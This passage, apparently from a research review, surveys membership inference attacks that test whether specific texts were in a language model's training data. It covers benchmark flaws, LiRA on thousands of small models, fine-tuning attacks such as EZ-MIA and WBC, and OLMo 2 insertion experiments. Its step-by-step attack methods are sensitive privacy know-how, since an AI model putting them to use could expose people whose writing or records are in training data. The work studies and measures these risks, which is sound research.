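The improvement is weak evidence that near-copies had been hiding a real signal, because choosing non-members with little overlap also selects unusual text, which has a higher loss for any model. On PubMed Central, counting words worked as well as attacking the model. Duan and colleagues recognise this problem and advise others not to filter test sets this way.

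The line between members and non-members matters for privacy because attacks can miss lightly edited training text. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced 5% of the tokens in members with others of similar meaning. At a cut-off that flagged 10% of real non-members, the loss attack flagged only about 2% of the edited members, and the reference attack flagged 4% to 8%. Replacing tokens at random reduced these rates further, even when only one token changed.

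The attacks therefore rated lightly edited training text as less likely to be in the data than text the model had never seen. This is correct under the usual definition of membership, because the edited passages are not members. But a person whose medical history is in the training data would still be worried if the test missed it because their copy was worded slightly differently.

### High scores from different dates

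Shi and colleagues had reported much better results. They built a test set called WikiMIA from Wikipedia articles about events. The members were 394 articles from before 2017, which models of the time had very probably trained on. The non-members were 394 articles created after the start of 2023, too late for those models to have trained on them. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the loss attack.

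This design guarantees that the non-members were not in the training data, but it breaks the membership game's rule that both groups must come from the same population. Duan and colleagues measured the effect by keeping their Wikipedia members, which date from before March 2020, and replacing the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. Against the largest Pythia model, Min-K%'s AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.72 and the reference attack's rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The model was the same, so the increase came entirely from the new non-members. With arXiv papers, the attacks generally became stronger the later the non-members were posted.

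One of Shi and colleagues' results also suggests that Min-K% detected something other than memorised wording. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the WikiMIA articles, and Min-K%'s AUC fell by at most 0.02 on any model. If the attack had mainly detected exact text from training, paraphrasing should have weakened it more, as rewording did in the experiment with edited members. Paraphrasing would not remove a difference in the age of the events.

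Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier test exactly, partly because the developers of some of its target models had not released their training data. They therefore do not claim that dates explain all of the difference.

### Classifiers that never saw the model

Das and colleagues tested eight such after-the-fact benchmarks for text and image models, including the LAION-MI captions described earlier. For each, they built a *blind* attack, which uses only the passages and never queries a model. Each blind attack did at least slightly better than the best published attack on the same benchmark.

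On WikiMIA, a simple blind rule labels a passage a member if the latest date in it is before 2023. This rule found 52% of members at an FPR of 5%, compared with 43% for Min-K%++, a refined version of Min-K% and the best published attack on this set. A *bag-of-words* classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, found 95% when trained on 80% of the passages and tested on the rest. Meeus and colleagues built a similar classifier and found that the words it relied on most were years, such as "2014" and "2023".

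Shi and colleagues used a second benchmark, BookMIA, to try to find out whether OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on copyrighted books. Its members come from books that OpenAI's models had memorised, and its non-members from books first published in 2023. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.88, and the bag-of-words classifier had 0.91. Some of the classifier's success came from recognising authors or characters. When no author appeared in both the classifier's training and test passages, its AUC fell to 0.80, below that of Min-K% but still far above chance.

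This undermines a claim about GPT-3. Shi and colleagues chose the Min-K% cut-off that best separated the two groups of books, then applied it to 100 other copyrighted books. For nearly 90 of them, it flagged more than half of the excerpts as training data. But a cut-off chosen this way may mostly separate older books from those published in 2023. OpenAI may well have used the 100 books, but the test can't show that without a comparison with older books that OpenAI left out, and outsiders don't know which those are.

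The third example shows how hard it is to fix the problem by matching the groups. In 2023, Meeus and other colleagues built a set of books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. The books in both groups were first published between 1850 and 1910, but the library added the members before February 2019 and the non-members later. Meanwhile, Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the start of its files. For example, a link that had ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html".

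Das and colleagues searched the first 1,000 characters for such details and found 55% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 19% for the published attack. They still found 17% using only the text of the books. Meeus and colleagues later re-examined the set themselves. Their word-count classifier still had an AUC of 0.89 after they cut the first and last 10% of each book, partly because books added more recently contained fewer racial slurs.

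Das and colleagues overstate their case when they say that the published attacks perform "worse than chance" on these sets. Most of their blind classifiers learned from labelled examples of both groups, while attacks like Min-K% did not. A better blind score means that the benchmark can't be used to determine whether an attack got anything from the model. It doesn't prove that the attack got nothing. The drop in scores when both groups come from the same source and period is more direct evidence. Meeus and colleagues ran the older attacks and five newer ones on the lightly filtered Pile sets, leaving out GitHub, and none did significantly better than guessing.

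### Text from before and after a checkpoint

Removing duplicates can also make the Pile's training and test parts differ, even though its creators split it at random. Suppose the collection contains two copies of a rare document. If both are in the training part, removing duplicates there leaves one. If each part has one, removing test documents that match the training data deletes the test copy. But if both are in the test part, both stay. Developers can avoid this by removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it, but researchers cannot do so once the model is trained.

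Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a way around this in *CheckMIABench*, published in June 2026. Pythia's developers shuffled the training data and recorded the order in which the model saw it. At any checkpoint during the first pass, the text already used is a random sample of the data, and so is the text still to come. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a checkpoint near the end of the first pass. For Pythia, this is step 97,000 of 143,000, since training went on for about one and a half passes.
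2. They draw members at random from the text used before that step.
3. They draw non-members from the text used in the next 1,500 steps, before the second pass begins.
4. They attack the model as it was at the checkpoint.

They did the same with OLMo 7B, the Allen Institute for AI's model with open training data. To check that the two groups matched, they trained blind classifiers on four representations of the text. The AUCs ranged from 0.490 to 0.505 for Pythia's data and from 0.491 to 0.496 for OLMo's, so the classifiers detected no difference.

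The attacks also performed near chance. Six attacks, including the loss attack, the compression correction, Min-K% and Min-K%++, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. On OLMo 7B, the best AUC was 0.521, from an attack called ReCaLL, which compares a passage's loss with and without other text in front of it. The standard error was about 0.013, so even that result is compatible with guessing.

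At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacks on Pythia found between 0.6% and 2.5% of members. An attack that adds small random changes to the model's weights found the most, 2.5% on the smallest model, but found 0.6% on the largest model tested.

These are the cleanest results for such attacks on pretraining data, but they have limits. Wang and colleagues did not include the reference attack, the only one clearly above chance on most sources in the 2024 tests. They also lacked the resources to run attacks that pretrain many reference models, which may do better. Each test used 1,000 members, so if the model had memorised one passage in 10,000, the sample would probably contain none of them. As with patients in medical models, an average score near chance does not show that everyone is safe.

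Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about typical passages. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether models have trained on test questions, attributes the reported success of these attacks largely to how researchers built the two groups.

### Attacks that use context

In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, a response to the results of Duan and colleagues, Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) argue that the attacks were failing because they were badly suited to language models. They point out that averaging over a whole passage discards information about where the model predicted well. A model may rely on memorised text mainly where the preceding words leave the next one uncertain, for example near the start of a passage.

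Their attack, CAMIA, combines several signals:

- the average loss over the first few hundred tokens
- how quickly the loss falls as the passage goes on, and how much it fluctuates
- how many tokens have a low loss, so that one extreme value cannot dominate
- the loss divided by the share of tokens that are different from each other, which corrects for repetition
- how much the loss falls when the model reads the passage a second time, which tends to be less for members because their loss is already low

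One version of CAMIA compares each signal with its values for known non-members and adds up the results. The other trains a classifier on known members and non-members. The researchers trained it on 30% of the test data, far more than an outsider would usually have.

The reported gains are large for some sources. Against a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the trained version found 33% of members among arXiv papers at an FPR of 1%, compared with 21% for Min-K% and 14% for the loss attack. On GitHub code, it found 65%, compared with 42% for the best older attack.

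These figures come from the low-overlap sets, whose non-members are unusual text. Chang and colleagues also report the results of a blind word-count classifier on these sets, and results for the lightly filtered sets that Duan and colleagues used in their main test. The table gives AUCs, with the better version of CAMIA in each case.

| Source | Blind classifier, low-overlap set | CAMIA, low-overlap set | CAMIA, lightly filtered set |
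|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Maths exercises | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| GitHub code | 0.82 | 0.91 | – |
| PubMed Central | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Hacker News | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Web pages | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

CAMIA beats the blind classifier on every source, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign of a real attack. But CAMIA could do this without detecting any memorised text, because a language model's probabilities measure how unusual a passage is much more precisely than word counts do, whether or not the model trained on it. On the lightly filtered sets, where the blind classifier was at chance, CAMIA was close to chance too.

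Chang and colleagues explain that drop differently. They think the lightly filtered non-members share so much text with the training data that it is unclear whether they count as non-members, which makes any attack harder. Both explanations fit the numbers. Running CAMIA on the same passages with a similar model not trained on the Pile would help decide between them. If that model gave similar scores, the attack would be detecting unusual text.

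CheckMIABench did not test CAMIA, but the benchmark *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026) includes it among 15 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. *OLMo-Detect* matches members to non-members by text quality, date and vocabulary. It also has a version without this matching, so researchers can measure how much of an attack's score comes from differences between the two groups.

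## Thousands of small language models trained to test a stronger attack

Most of the attacks on Pythia and OLMo used no shadow models. They may have scored near chance because they were too weak, or because a model trained on each text about once reveals very little about which texts it was trained on. Running LiRA would help to decide between these explanations, but most research groups can't afford to pretrain the shadow models it needs.

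Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran this test on smaller models in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They pretrained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Their largest training sets had about 50 million texts, while earlier studies with strong attacks used fewer than 100,000.

### Random halves of a web collection

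The texts came from C4, a public collection of cleaned-up web pages. The basic experiment works as follows:

1. The researchers fix a pool of texts, for example 20 million.
2. They train each model on a different random half of the pool.
3. They pick one model as the target and use 128 others as shadow models. For any given text, about 64 of these trained on it and 64 did not.
4. They run LiRA on every text, using the model's average loss over the text's tokens.

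The member texts are chosen at random, so an attack can't identify them by their dates or vocabulary, as it could in WikiMIA. The attacker also has more advantages than any outsider would, including the target's exact training recipe and shadow models trained on the text in question.

To choose the number of shadow models, the researchers attacked a model with 140 million parameters, trained on about 7 million texts. LiRA's AUC was roughly 0.56 with two shadow models, 0.63 with 16 and 0.68 with 128. Going from 256 to 512 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so a lack of shadow models does not explain why it stayed below 0.7.

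The choice of signal affected the attack's performance more. When LiRA used logits, as it does for images, its AUC with 128 shadow models was 0.576 instead of 0.678.

RMIA, which was designed for attackers with few shadow models, was ahead when both attacks used eight, with an AUC of 0.643 against 0.594. With 128 shadow models, RMIA's AUC was 0.658 and it was behind. In a separate test on a smaller model, removing RMIA's comparison with population records left its AUC about the same. This is consistent with the proof that the simplest version of RMIA gains nothing from that comparison.

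### Model size and the amount of text

The main experiment imitated ordinary pretraining. Each model read its data once and trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, following a common rule called Chinchilla scaling. The largest model therefore trained on about 20 billion tokens.

| Parameters | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
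| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Every score is above chance, so language models leak membership after a single pass. But even this well-equipped attacker never reached 0.7, and did only a little better than guessing against the largest model.

Hayes and colleagues expected exposure to stay about level because the training data grew in proportion to the model. They have no firm explanation for the drop at 489 million parameters. They suggest that small differences between training runs can matter a lot where the attack finds very few members, and that Chinchilla scaling may not be the right rule for choosing the amount of data. The first suggestion can explain little of the fall in AUC from 0.689 to 0.547, because AUC depends little on the strictest cut-offs.

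Training settings are a more likely cause of the zigzag in the table. In another experiment, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.573 after its first pass over the same amount of data, compared with 0.678 in the main experiment. The researchers attribute the difference to the learning rates. If the learning rate can change one model's AUC by 0.1, it could also produce much of the zigzag.

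Two further experiments varied model size and training data separately. When models of every size trained on the same number of texts, about 8.3 million, larger models were consistently more vulnerable to the attack. Results for the larger models also varied more from run to run, and the attack failed completely against one of them at low false positive rates.

When the model was kept at 140 million parameters and the training set ranged from 50,000 to 10 million texts, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with around 1 million texts and was below 0.7 at both ends of the range. A model that makes one pass over 50,000 texts has had little training, which may be why members of a very small dataset were not easier to detect.

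### Reading the same text again

Duan and colleagues had found that attacks improve when a model makes more passes over its data, but their models with more passes also had fewer distinct texts. Hayes and colleagues could separate the two effects. They trained a model with 44 million parameters in two ways, keeping the total amount of reading the same:

| Training | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|
| All of the data, once | 0.620 |
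| Half of the data, after the first pass | 0.628 |
| Half of the data, after the second pass | 0.744 |

Halving the data hardly changed the score, and nearly all of the increase came from the second pass. Ten passes over a fixed set of 7 million texts raised the attack's AUC against the 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797. With about 500,000 texts, the AUC against the same kind of model rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three. After 13 passes, the attack separated members from non-members almost perfectly.

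The extra passes raised the typical member's score but did not make the highest scores more reliable signs of membership. In the 44-million-parameter model, the second pass did not improve the true positive rate at low false positive rates, and at some cut-offs the attack found fewer members than after the first pass. The longer run with 7 million texts showed a similar pattern.

Duplicate texts in the data had no visible effect on the attack's average success. The AUC was 0.683 for models trained on C4 and 0.680 after the researchers removed texts with the same opening. But this removed only about 4% of the collection, and a strong effect on the few texts with many copies would hardly change an average over millions.

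### How good is the best accusation?

Hayes and colleagues report mostly AUC, but they also measured how often LiRA's highest-ranked predictions were correct. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were members.

That is a precision of 71% in a test where half the texts were members. If only 1% had been members, about 2% of equally confident accusations would have been correct. The AUC of 0.678 is not far below the 0.72 that LiRA reached on CIFAR-10 images, but LiRA's precision on those images was 99% in a balanced test at an FPR of 0.1%.

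### Answers that change with the random seed

To see how much the attack's answer depends on chance, the researchers retrained a target model on the same texts, making 125 copies with 140 million parameters and 127 with 302 million. They changed only the random seed, which set the order of the texts, and kept the same 128 shadow models.

For each text, they measured the *flip rate*, the chance that the attack gives different answers for two of these copies. If the attack flags a text in a share θ (theta) of all possible copies, then:

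flip rate = θ(1 − θ) + (1 − θ)θ = 2θ(1 − θ)

A text that the attack always or never flags has a flip rate of 0. One that it flags nine times in ten has a flip rate of 0.18, and one that it flags half the time has the maximum of 0.5. With 125 copies, Hayes and colleagues call the answers statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip if the attack answers "member" for between 52 and 73 of them.

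At a false positive rate of 2%, 18.4% of members fell into this band. At a rate of 0.1%, 15.4% of the members the attack correctly identified were in the band. Hayes and colleagues conclude that many correct answers are due to chance rather than reliable inference.

At an FPR of 2%, this attack flags a non-member in about 2 copies out of 100 on average, whereas a coin flip would flag it in about 50, so calling these answers a "coin flip" is misleading. A member that the attack flags in 50 copies out of 100 is unusually exposed, and a single flag is real evidence that the text was in the data. The instability mainly causes the attack to miss members, as it does with this text in the other 50 copies.

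The 2% is an average over all non-members, but the attack may wrongly flag some of them as members much more often. The experiment can't identify these texts because every copy was trained on the same data, so no text was a member for some copies and a non-member for others.

### Late, long and unusual texts

Texts used near the end of training tended to be easier to detect, probably because later training partly overwrites what the model learned from earlier texts. But even among texts used at the same training step, the chance of a correct answer could differ by more than 15 percentage points.

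Hayes and colleagues also compared the 1,000 members that LiRA identified most confidently with the 1,000 that it most confidently got wrong. The easily detected texts tended to be longer, with more words that are rare in the rest of the collection and more symbols outside the model's vocabulary. Unusual images and medical records were also the most exposed. This suggests that a long post full of uncommon names puts a person at more risk than a short, ordinary one.

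### Detecting a text without being able to extract it

Researchers often treat membership inference and training-data extraction as signs of the same memorisation. To compare them, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50 exactly.

The highest probability of the model reproducing the rest of a text from its opening was about 0.0067. At that rate, an attacker who had the opening would need roughly 340 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the rest. For most of the texts, both members and non-members, the probability was around 10⁻⁴⁴ or lower, so no feasible number of attempts would be enough. The researchers found no correlation between how strongly LiRA flagged a text and how easily the model would reproduce it.

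Membership inference can compare the probabilities that the target and other models give a text, while extraction requires the target to generate the text. Suppose models that weren't trained on a text give its continuation a probability of 10⁻⁴⁸, and the target gives it 10⁻⁴⁴. The target's probability is ten thousand times higher, which could be strong evidence that it was trained on the text, but it is still so low that the target will practically never generate that continuation.

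The experiment only partly supports the general conclusion that membership inference and extraction measure different things. It covers one small model after one pass over the training data, and only the texts that LiRA ranked highest. It shows that an attacker can detect that a text was used in training without being able to extract it, but not that a model could recite a text that a strong membership attack would miss.

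### Fine-tuned models

Developers often *fine-tune* a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as a company's emails or a hospital's notes. Fine-tuning usually involves several passes over the data, which is the condition under which LiRA did best. The data are also more likely to be private than pretraining data.

An attacker also doesn't need to train a reference model if the target was fine-tuned from a public model, as many are. The public model is a good reference because it hasn't been through the fine-tuning, so the difference between the two models' predictions shows what the fine-tuning changed. Two attacks published in January 2026 measure this difference on individual tokens instead of using the average loss. They therefore require the probability of each token, which open models and some online services provide.

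#### Tokens the model gets wrong

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at *error positions*, where the fine-tuned model's first choice for the next token is not the token in the text. Their attack, EZ-MIA, works as follows:

1. The attacker runs the text through the fine-tuned model and the original model.
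2. At each error position, the attacker subtracts the original model's log probability for the correct token from the fine-tuned model's.
3. The attacker adds up all the increases to get P, and the sizes of all the decreases to get N.
4. The score is P / N, and a high score suggests a member.

Here are two texts with five error positions each, with invented changes:

| Text | Changes in log probability | P | N | Score |
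|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6, +0.4, −0.2, +0.2, −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4 |
| B | +0.9, −0.4, −0.3, +0.1, −0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Fine-tuning has made most of A's difficult tokens more likely, even though the fine-tuned model still gets them wrong, so A is the more likely member. The original model usually also predicts the tokens that the fine-tuned model gets right, so comparing the two models on those tokens reveals little.

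Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens, going through the set three times. They kept the version with the lowest loss on separate text to avoid exaggerating the overfitting. They then tested it, using another 10,000 passages as non-members.

| Fine-tuning data | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 1% | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
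| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | 0.984 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| AG News (short news items) | 0.950 | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| XSum (news articles) | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |

On WikiText, the best earlier attack tested found 17.5% of members at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, and 1.8% at an FPR of 0.1%. Even with the new attack, if only 1% of the suspected passages were members, about 40% of those flagged at an FPR of 1% would be members, and about 59% of those flagged at 0.1%.

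The method of fine-tuning made a very large difference. *LoRA* is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. On XSum, these were the TPRs at an FPR of 1%:

| Model | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA does not make a model safe, however. When the researchers used it to fine-tune Llama 2 7B on AG News, the attack found 46.7% of members at the same FPR. The larger models leaked more with either method.

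#### Many small comparisons

In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) first asked why average loss works poorly. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters for three passes over 10,000 educational texts, then compared it with the original model on 10 million tokens. Fine-tuning lowered the loss per token by 0.393 on members and by 0.331 on non-members.

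A few words can easily outweigh this difference of 0.062. Suppose a technical term that appears throughout the fine-tuning data becomes much easier to predict, and its loss falls by 8. In a text of 100 tokens, that one word lowers the average loss by 0.08, whether or not the text was in the data.

Members and non-members differed most clearly on the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted *worse* than the original model did. Learning the vocabulary of a new subject makes other words less likely, but training on a text partly prevents this for the words in it. This would also help explain EZ-MIA's success, because it makes N smaller for members.

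Chen and colleagues' attack, WBC, slides a window along the text, a few tokens at a time. At each position, it counts a vote for membership if the fine-tuned model's loss is lower than the original model's. It repeats this with windows of several sizes, and the score is the share of votes in favour. A single word can change only the votes of the few windows that contain it, however much the two models' losses on that word differ.

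Across eleven datasets, WBC had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest of thirteen older attacks. At an FPR of 1%, it found 14.6% of members on average, up from 5.2%. These figures are well below EZ-MIA's on GPT-2, but the models and datasets differ, so we can't tell from the figures which attack is better.

#### Why the results do not carry over to pretraining

Neither set of results shows that an attacker could find a person's text in a model's pretraining data. Fine-tuning used 10,000 texts three times each, while pretraining may use many millions of texts about once each. In the experiments by Hayes and colleagues, three passes over 500,000 texts were enough for an AUC of 0.944, so high scores on a much smaller set are unsurprising.

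Fine-tuning was also the last training these models received, so no later training could overwrite its effects. A pretrained model has no useful earlier version to compare it with, because its weights were random before pretraining. An attacker has to compare it with some other language model, which was trained on different data and behaves differently. The reference attack that did this reached only 0.58 on Pythia.

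The two attacks cast doubt on Hayes and colleagues' claim that their pretraining results set an upper limit on what weaker attacks can achieve. Their version of LiRA reduces each text to its average loss, a measure that Ilić, Chen and their colleagues improved on by looking at single tokens. A shadow-model attack that used token-level signals might exceed 0.7 on the same models. Hayes and colleagues' results are still the best available benchmark for pretrained models.

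### What remains unknown about frontier models

The largest model that Hayes and colleagues attacked has about 1 billion parameters. The largest language models have trillions, according to Chen and colleagues, and developers train them on far more text. The experiments provide no reliable way to extrapolate to that scale. Larger models leaked more when the amount of text stayed the same, but the pattern was irregular when the text grew with the model. The low score at 1 billion parameters may be due more to that model's training settings than to its size.

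Developers also train models differently from the main experiment. Some use much more than 20 tokens per parameter, and some repeat the sources they consider best, which could leave people in those sources more exposed than people on an ordinary web page. Developers then fine-tune frontier models on smaller datasets. The largest model in Ilić and colleagues' tests had 14 billion parameters, and none of these studies tested a frontier developer's own fine-tuning data.

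An outsider could not run LiRA on a frontier model, because that would require pretraining many similar models. The developer has the data and the training recipe, but would have to pay for the same training.

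## OLMo 2: documents inserted by coin flip, and tests that pool many documents

A writer might want to use a membership test in court to prove that a company trained a model on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no such test can prove this for a commercial model. The writer would have to show that the test has a low false-positive rate, which for a given text is the chance that the test would flag it if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring that chance requires versions of the model trained without the text, which an outsider can't produce.

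Measuring a test's false positive rate on other texts that the model never saw can give the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all models would predict well by luck, without training on it, while every other unseen text gets a high loss. A test that flags low losses would wrongly flag this text half the time, yet its false positive rate on the other texts would be zero.

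Finding suitable non-members is also difficult, as the blind classifiers on WikiMIA showed. Some researchers compare papers posted in the month before a model's data cut-off with papers posted in the month after, so that the two groups look alike. But this can only test texts from around the cut-off. The developer may also have last copied the website hosting the papers a year before the cut-off, in which case none of the supposed members are in the data.

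The objection is convincing where someone needs proof, though an employer could still act on weaker evidence.

### Evidence that doesn't need the missing model

Zhang and colleagues recommend other kinds of evidence. One is a random canary, such as a nine-digit number in the hidden code of a web page. The owner draws the number at random before publishing the page. Later, the owner ranks it by the model's loss among N candidates, the rest of which are random numbers that the owner never published. If the model didn't train on the page, the real number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so:

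chance of landing in the top k by luck ≤ k / N

If the planted number has the lowest loss among 1,000 candidates, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%. The owner doesn't need another model, because the randomness comes from the draw, not the training. The number must mean nothing to readers, so that nobody repeats it elsewhere.

Watermarking applies the same kind of randomness throughout a text. A secret key randomly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the watermarked text uses green words slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text learns the same preference. According to Zhang and colleagues, a test can detect the preference when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. One person contributes far less than that to a pretraining collection.

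The third option is to make the model reproduce a long, unusual passage from a short prompt. A model is very unlikely to do this unless it trained on the passage. Few people could use this option, since Hayes and colleagues found that even the texts LiRA flagged most strongly were practically impossible to extract. Canaries and watermarks have to be in place before the developer collects the data, so they can't help with old posts.

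### One training stage, run twice

For one open model, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, created a close substitute for the missing model. OLMo 2 1B has 1 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained it on 4 trillion tokens and then trained it on another 50 billion in a stage called *mid-training*. The institute released the model from before and after this stage, along with the data and the random seed that determines their order. Banaei and colleagues could therefore repeat the stage with one small change:

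1. They collected documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. For the main test, they removed any that shared a run of 40 or more words with the model's earlier or mid-training data.
2. They formed 7,814 pairs. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths, and were about equally hard for the model to predict before the stage.
3. A coin flip for each pair decided which document to insert and which to leave out.
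4. They re-ran the whole stage with the original data in the original order, but replaced about 0.2% of the 4,096-token chunks with the chosen documents.
5. They scored both documents in each pair under the new model and under the one that the institute had released.

The released model trained on the same text as the new one, apart from the replaced chunks. It is an imperfect counterfactual for any single document because it lacks all the inserted documents, not just that one, and because some hardware and software settings differed between the runs.

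A document's *gain* is the change in its average log probability per token:

gain = average log probability in the new model − average log probability in the released model

If an inserted paper gains 0.06 and its partner gains 0.04, the estimated effect of inserting the paper is 0.02. Subtracting the partner's gain removes the part that comes from what the new model learned about such papers in general.

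The main results cover 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with each inserted document appearing once among 50 billion training tokens. The average effect was 0.0221, which makes each token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

### Why most single documents stay hidden

An attacker doesn't know which document in a pair was inserted, and usually has only one document. Banaei and colleagues therefore also tested the gain by itself as an attack score. This is a version of the reference attack on Pythia, but with a nearly ideal reference model. Its AUC was 0.767, yet it found only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%.

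Training on a document raised its score slightly, but this effect was small compared with the differences between documents. The effect varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than its average. The increase was seldom large enough to distinguish the document from every kind of non-member.

The score also treats a short post and a long paper alike, although an average over a few hundred tokens is much noisier than one over ten thousand. The researchers therefore tried dividing each document's gain by its standard error:

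standardised score = gain / (spread of the token differences / √number of tokens)

They reduced the number of tokens slightly to allow for neighbouring tokens having similar differences. This raised the TPR to 8.8%, but the AUC only to 0.778. Nearly all the members they found were arXiv papers, because long documents have smaller standard errors.

Using one cut-off for every source caused further misses, because unused arXiv papers had the highest scores among non-members and raised the cut-off for everything else. Setting a separate cut-off for each group of documents raised the TPR at the same FPR to 16.5% for the plain score and 31.4% for the standardised one.

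Even with the plain score, the attack now found 52% of inserted StackExchange posts, compared with 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The average effect was similar for both, but it varied much less among the posts. This seems to conflict with Hayes and colleagues' finding that the most easily detected texts tended to be longer. However, arXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted tokens here, and the uneven effects of so much similar text may have obscured the effects of individual papers.

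This matters for privacy because most people's writing is more like a short public post than a scientific paper. In a test where half the candidates were members and the researchers aimed for at most 5% false accusations, the standardised score with separate cut-offs correctly flagged 1,265 of the 4,832 members and wrongly flagged 36 non-members. But when only 5% of candidates were members, it flagged about five.

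### Four grades of comparison model

No real attacker would have a released run that matches the target so closely, so Banaei and colleagues compared it with three weaker starting points. The strongest of these is another model the institute had released, trained with the same recipe and data but in a different random order. The next is the published model from before mid-training, and the weakest is having no comparison model. The table gives TPRs at an FPR of 1%.

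| Comparison model | AUC | TPR, plain score | TPR, standardised score | TPR, standardised score and separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released run with the same data order | 0.767 | 3.8% | 8.8% | 31.4% |
| Same recipe, different data order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.1% | 20.2% |
| Model from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| None (best attack tested) | 0.566 | 1.6% | – | – |

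The model with a different data order did almost as well as the closest match, except with separate cut-offs. An attacker therefore needs very similar data and enough computing power to repeat the stage, but not the developer's random seed. That is realistic for a small open model, but the developers of most commercial models don't publish their data.

The last row helps explain the near-chance results on Pythia. The best attack without a comparison model measures how surprising each token is, given what the model expected at that point. Min-K% had an AUC of only 0.527. A good comparison model could still reveal traces of the same documents, so a failed attack without one doesn't show that a model has retained nothing.

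A stronger attack might find more, since the researchers had no shadow models trained on these documents and so couldn't run the full version of LiRA. On the other hand, every inserted document began at the start of a chunk, which may have made it easier to detect than ordinary training text.

### Unused papers gained too

The scores of the arXiv papers that the researchers left out rose by 0.0421 on average, more than the 0.0232 that insertion added to a paper's score. The new model had trained on many other papers in the same fields and had become better at predicting papers in general. Scores rose by 0.0107 for unused Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for unused StackExchange posts. Differences in hardware and software may have contributed, but the largest gain was for arXiv, the source with the most inserted text.

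Someone who compared the two models on an unused paper would see the paper's probability rise and might wrongly conclude that the new model had trained on it. A close comparison model doesn't prevent this mistake, so the tester also needs to measure how much the probability of similar unused documents rose.

### Repeated documents, forgetting and later training

Some of the arXiv papers appeared more than once. The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

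| Copies in the training data | Average effect | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The attack began to find most members somewhere between four and eight copies. Each number of copies above one had only about 100 pairs, so a single high-scoring non-member could change these TPRs a lot. Still, a person whose biography appears on several websites is probably much easier to detect than someone mentioned once.

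A document's position in training made little difference to how detectable it was at the end, because two effects of the training schedule happened to roughly cancel out. The learning rate was highest at the start, so early documents left traces about four times as strong as late ones, but later training erased most of that early effect. Documents from the first 4,000 of the 23,852 training steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect, compared with 82% for those inserted after step 20,000. A different schedule could make early or late documents easier to detect.

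Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions before releasing it. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the institute's full procedure, which includes example conversations, preference data and reinforcement learning. Afterwards, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell to 0.697, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% was 4.7%.

However, the documents with the strongest traces were often no longer the same ones, and the AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745. The comparison model had also gone through exactly the same later training, which an outsider would find hard to copy.

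### Why pooling works

A trace that is too weak to identify one document can be strong evidence about a collection. Suppose the effect has an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ across pairs. If the pairs are independent, the average of m of them still centres on μ, but its standard deviation shrinks:

standard deviation of the average = σ / √m

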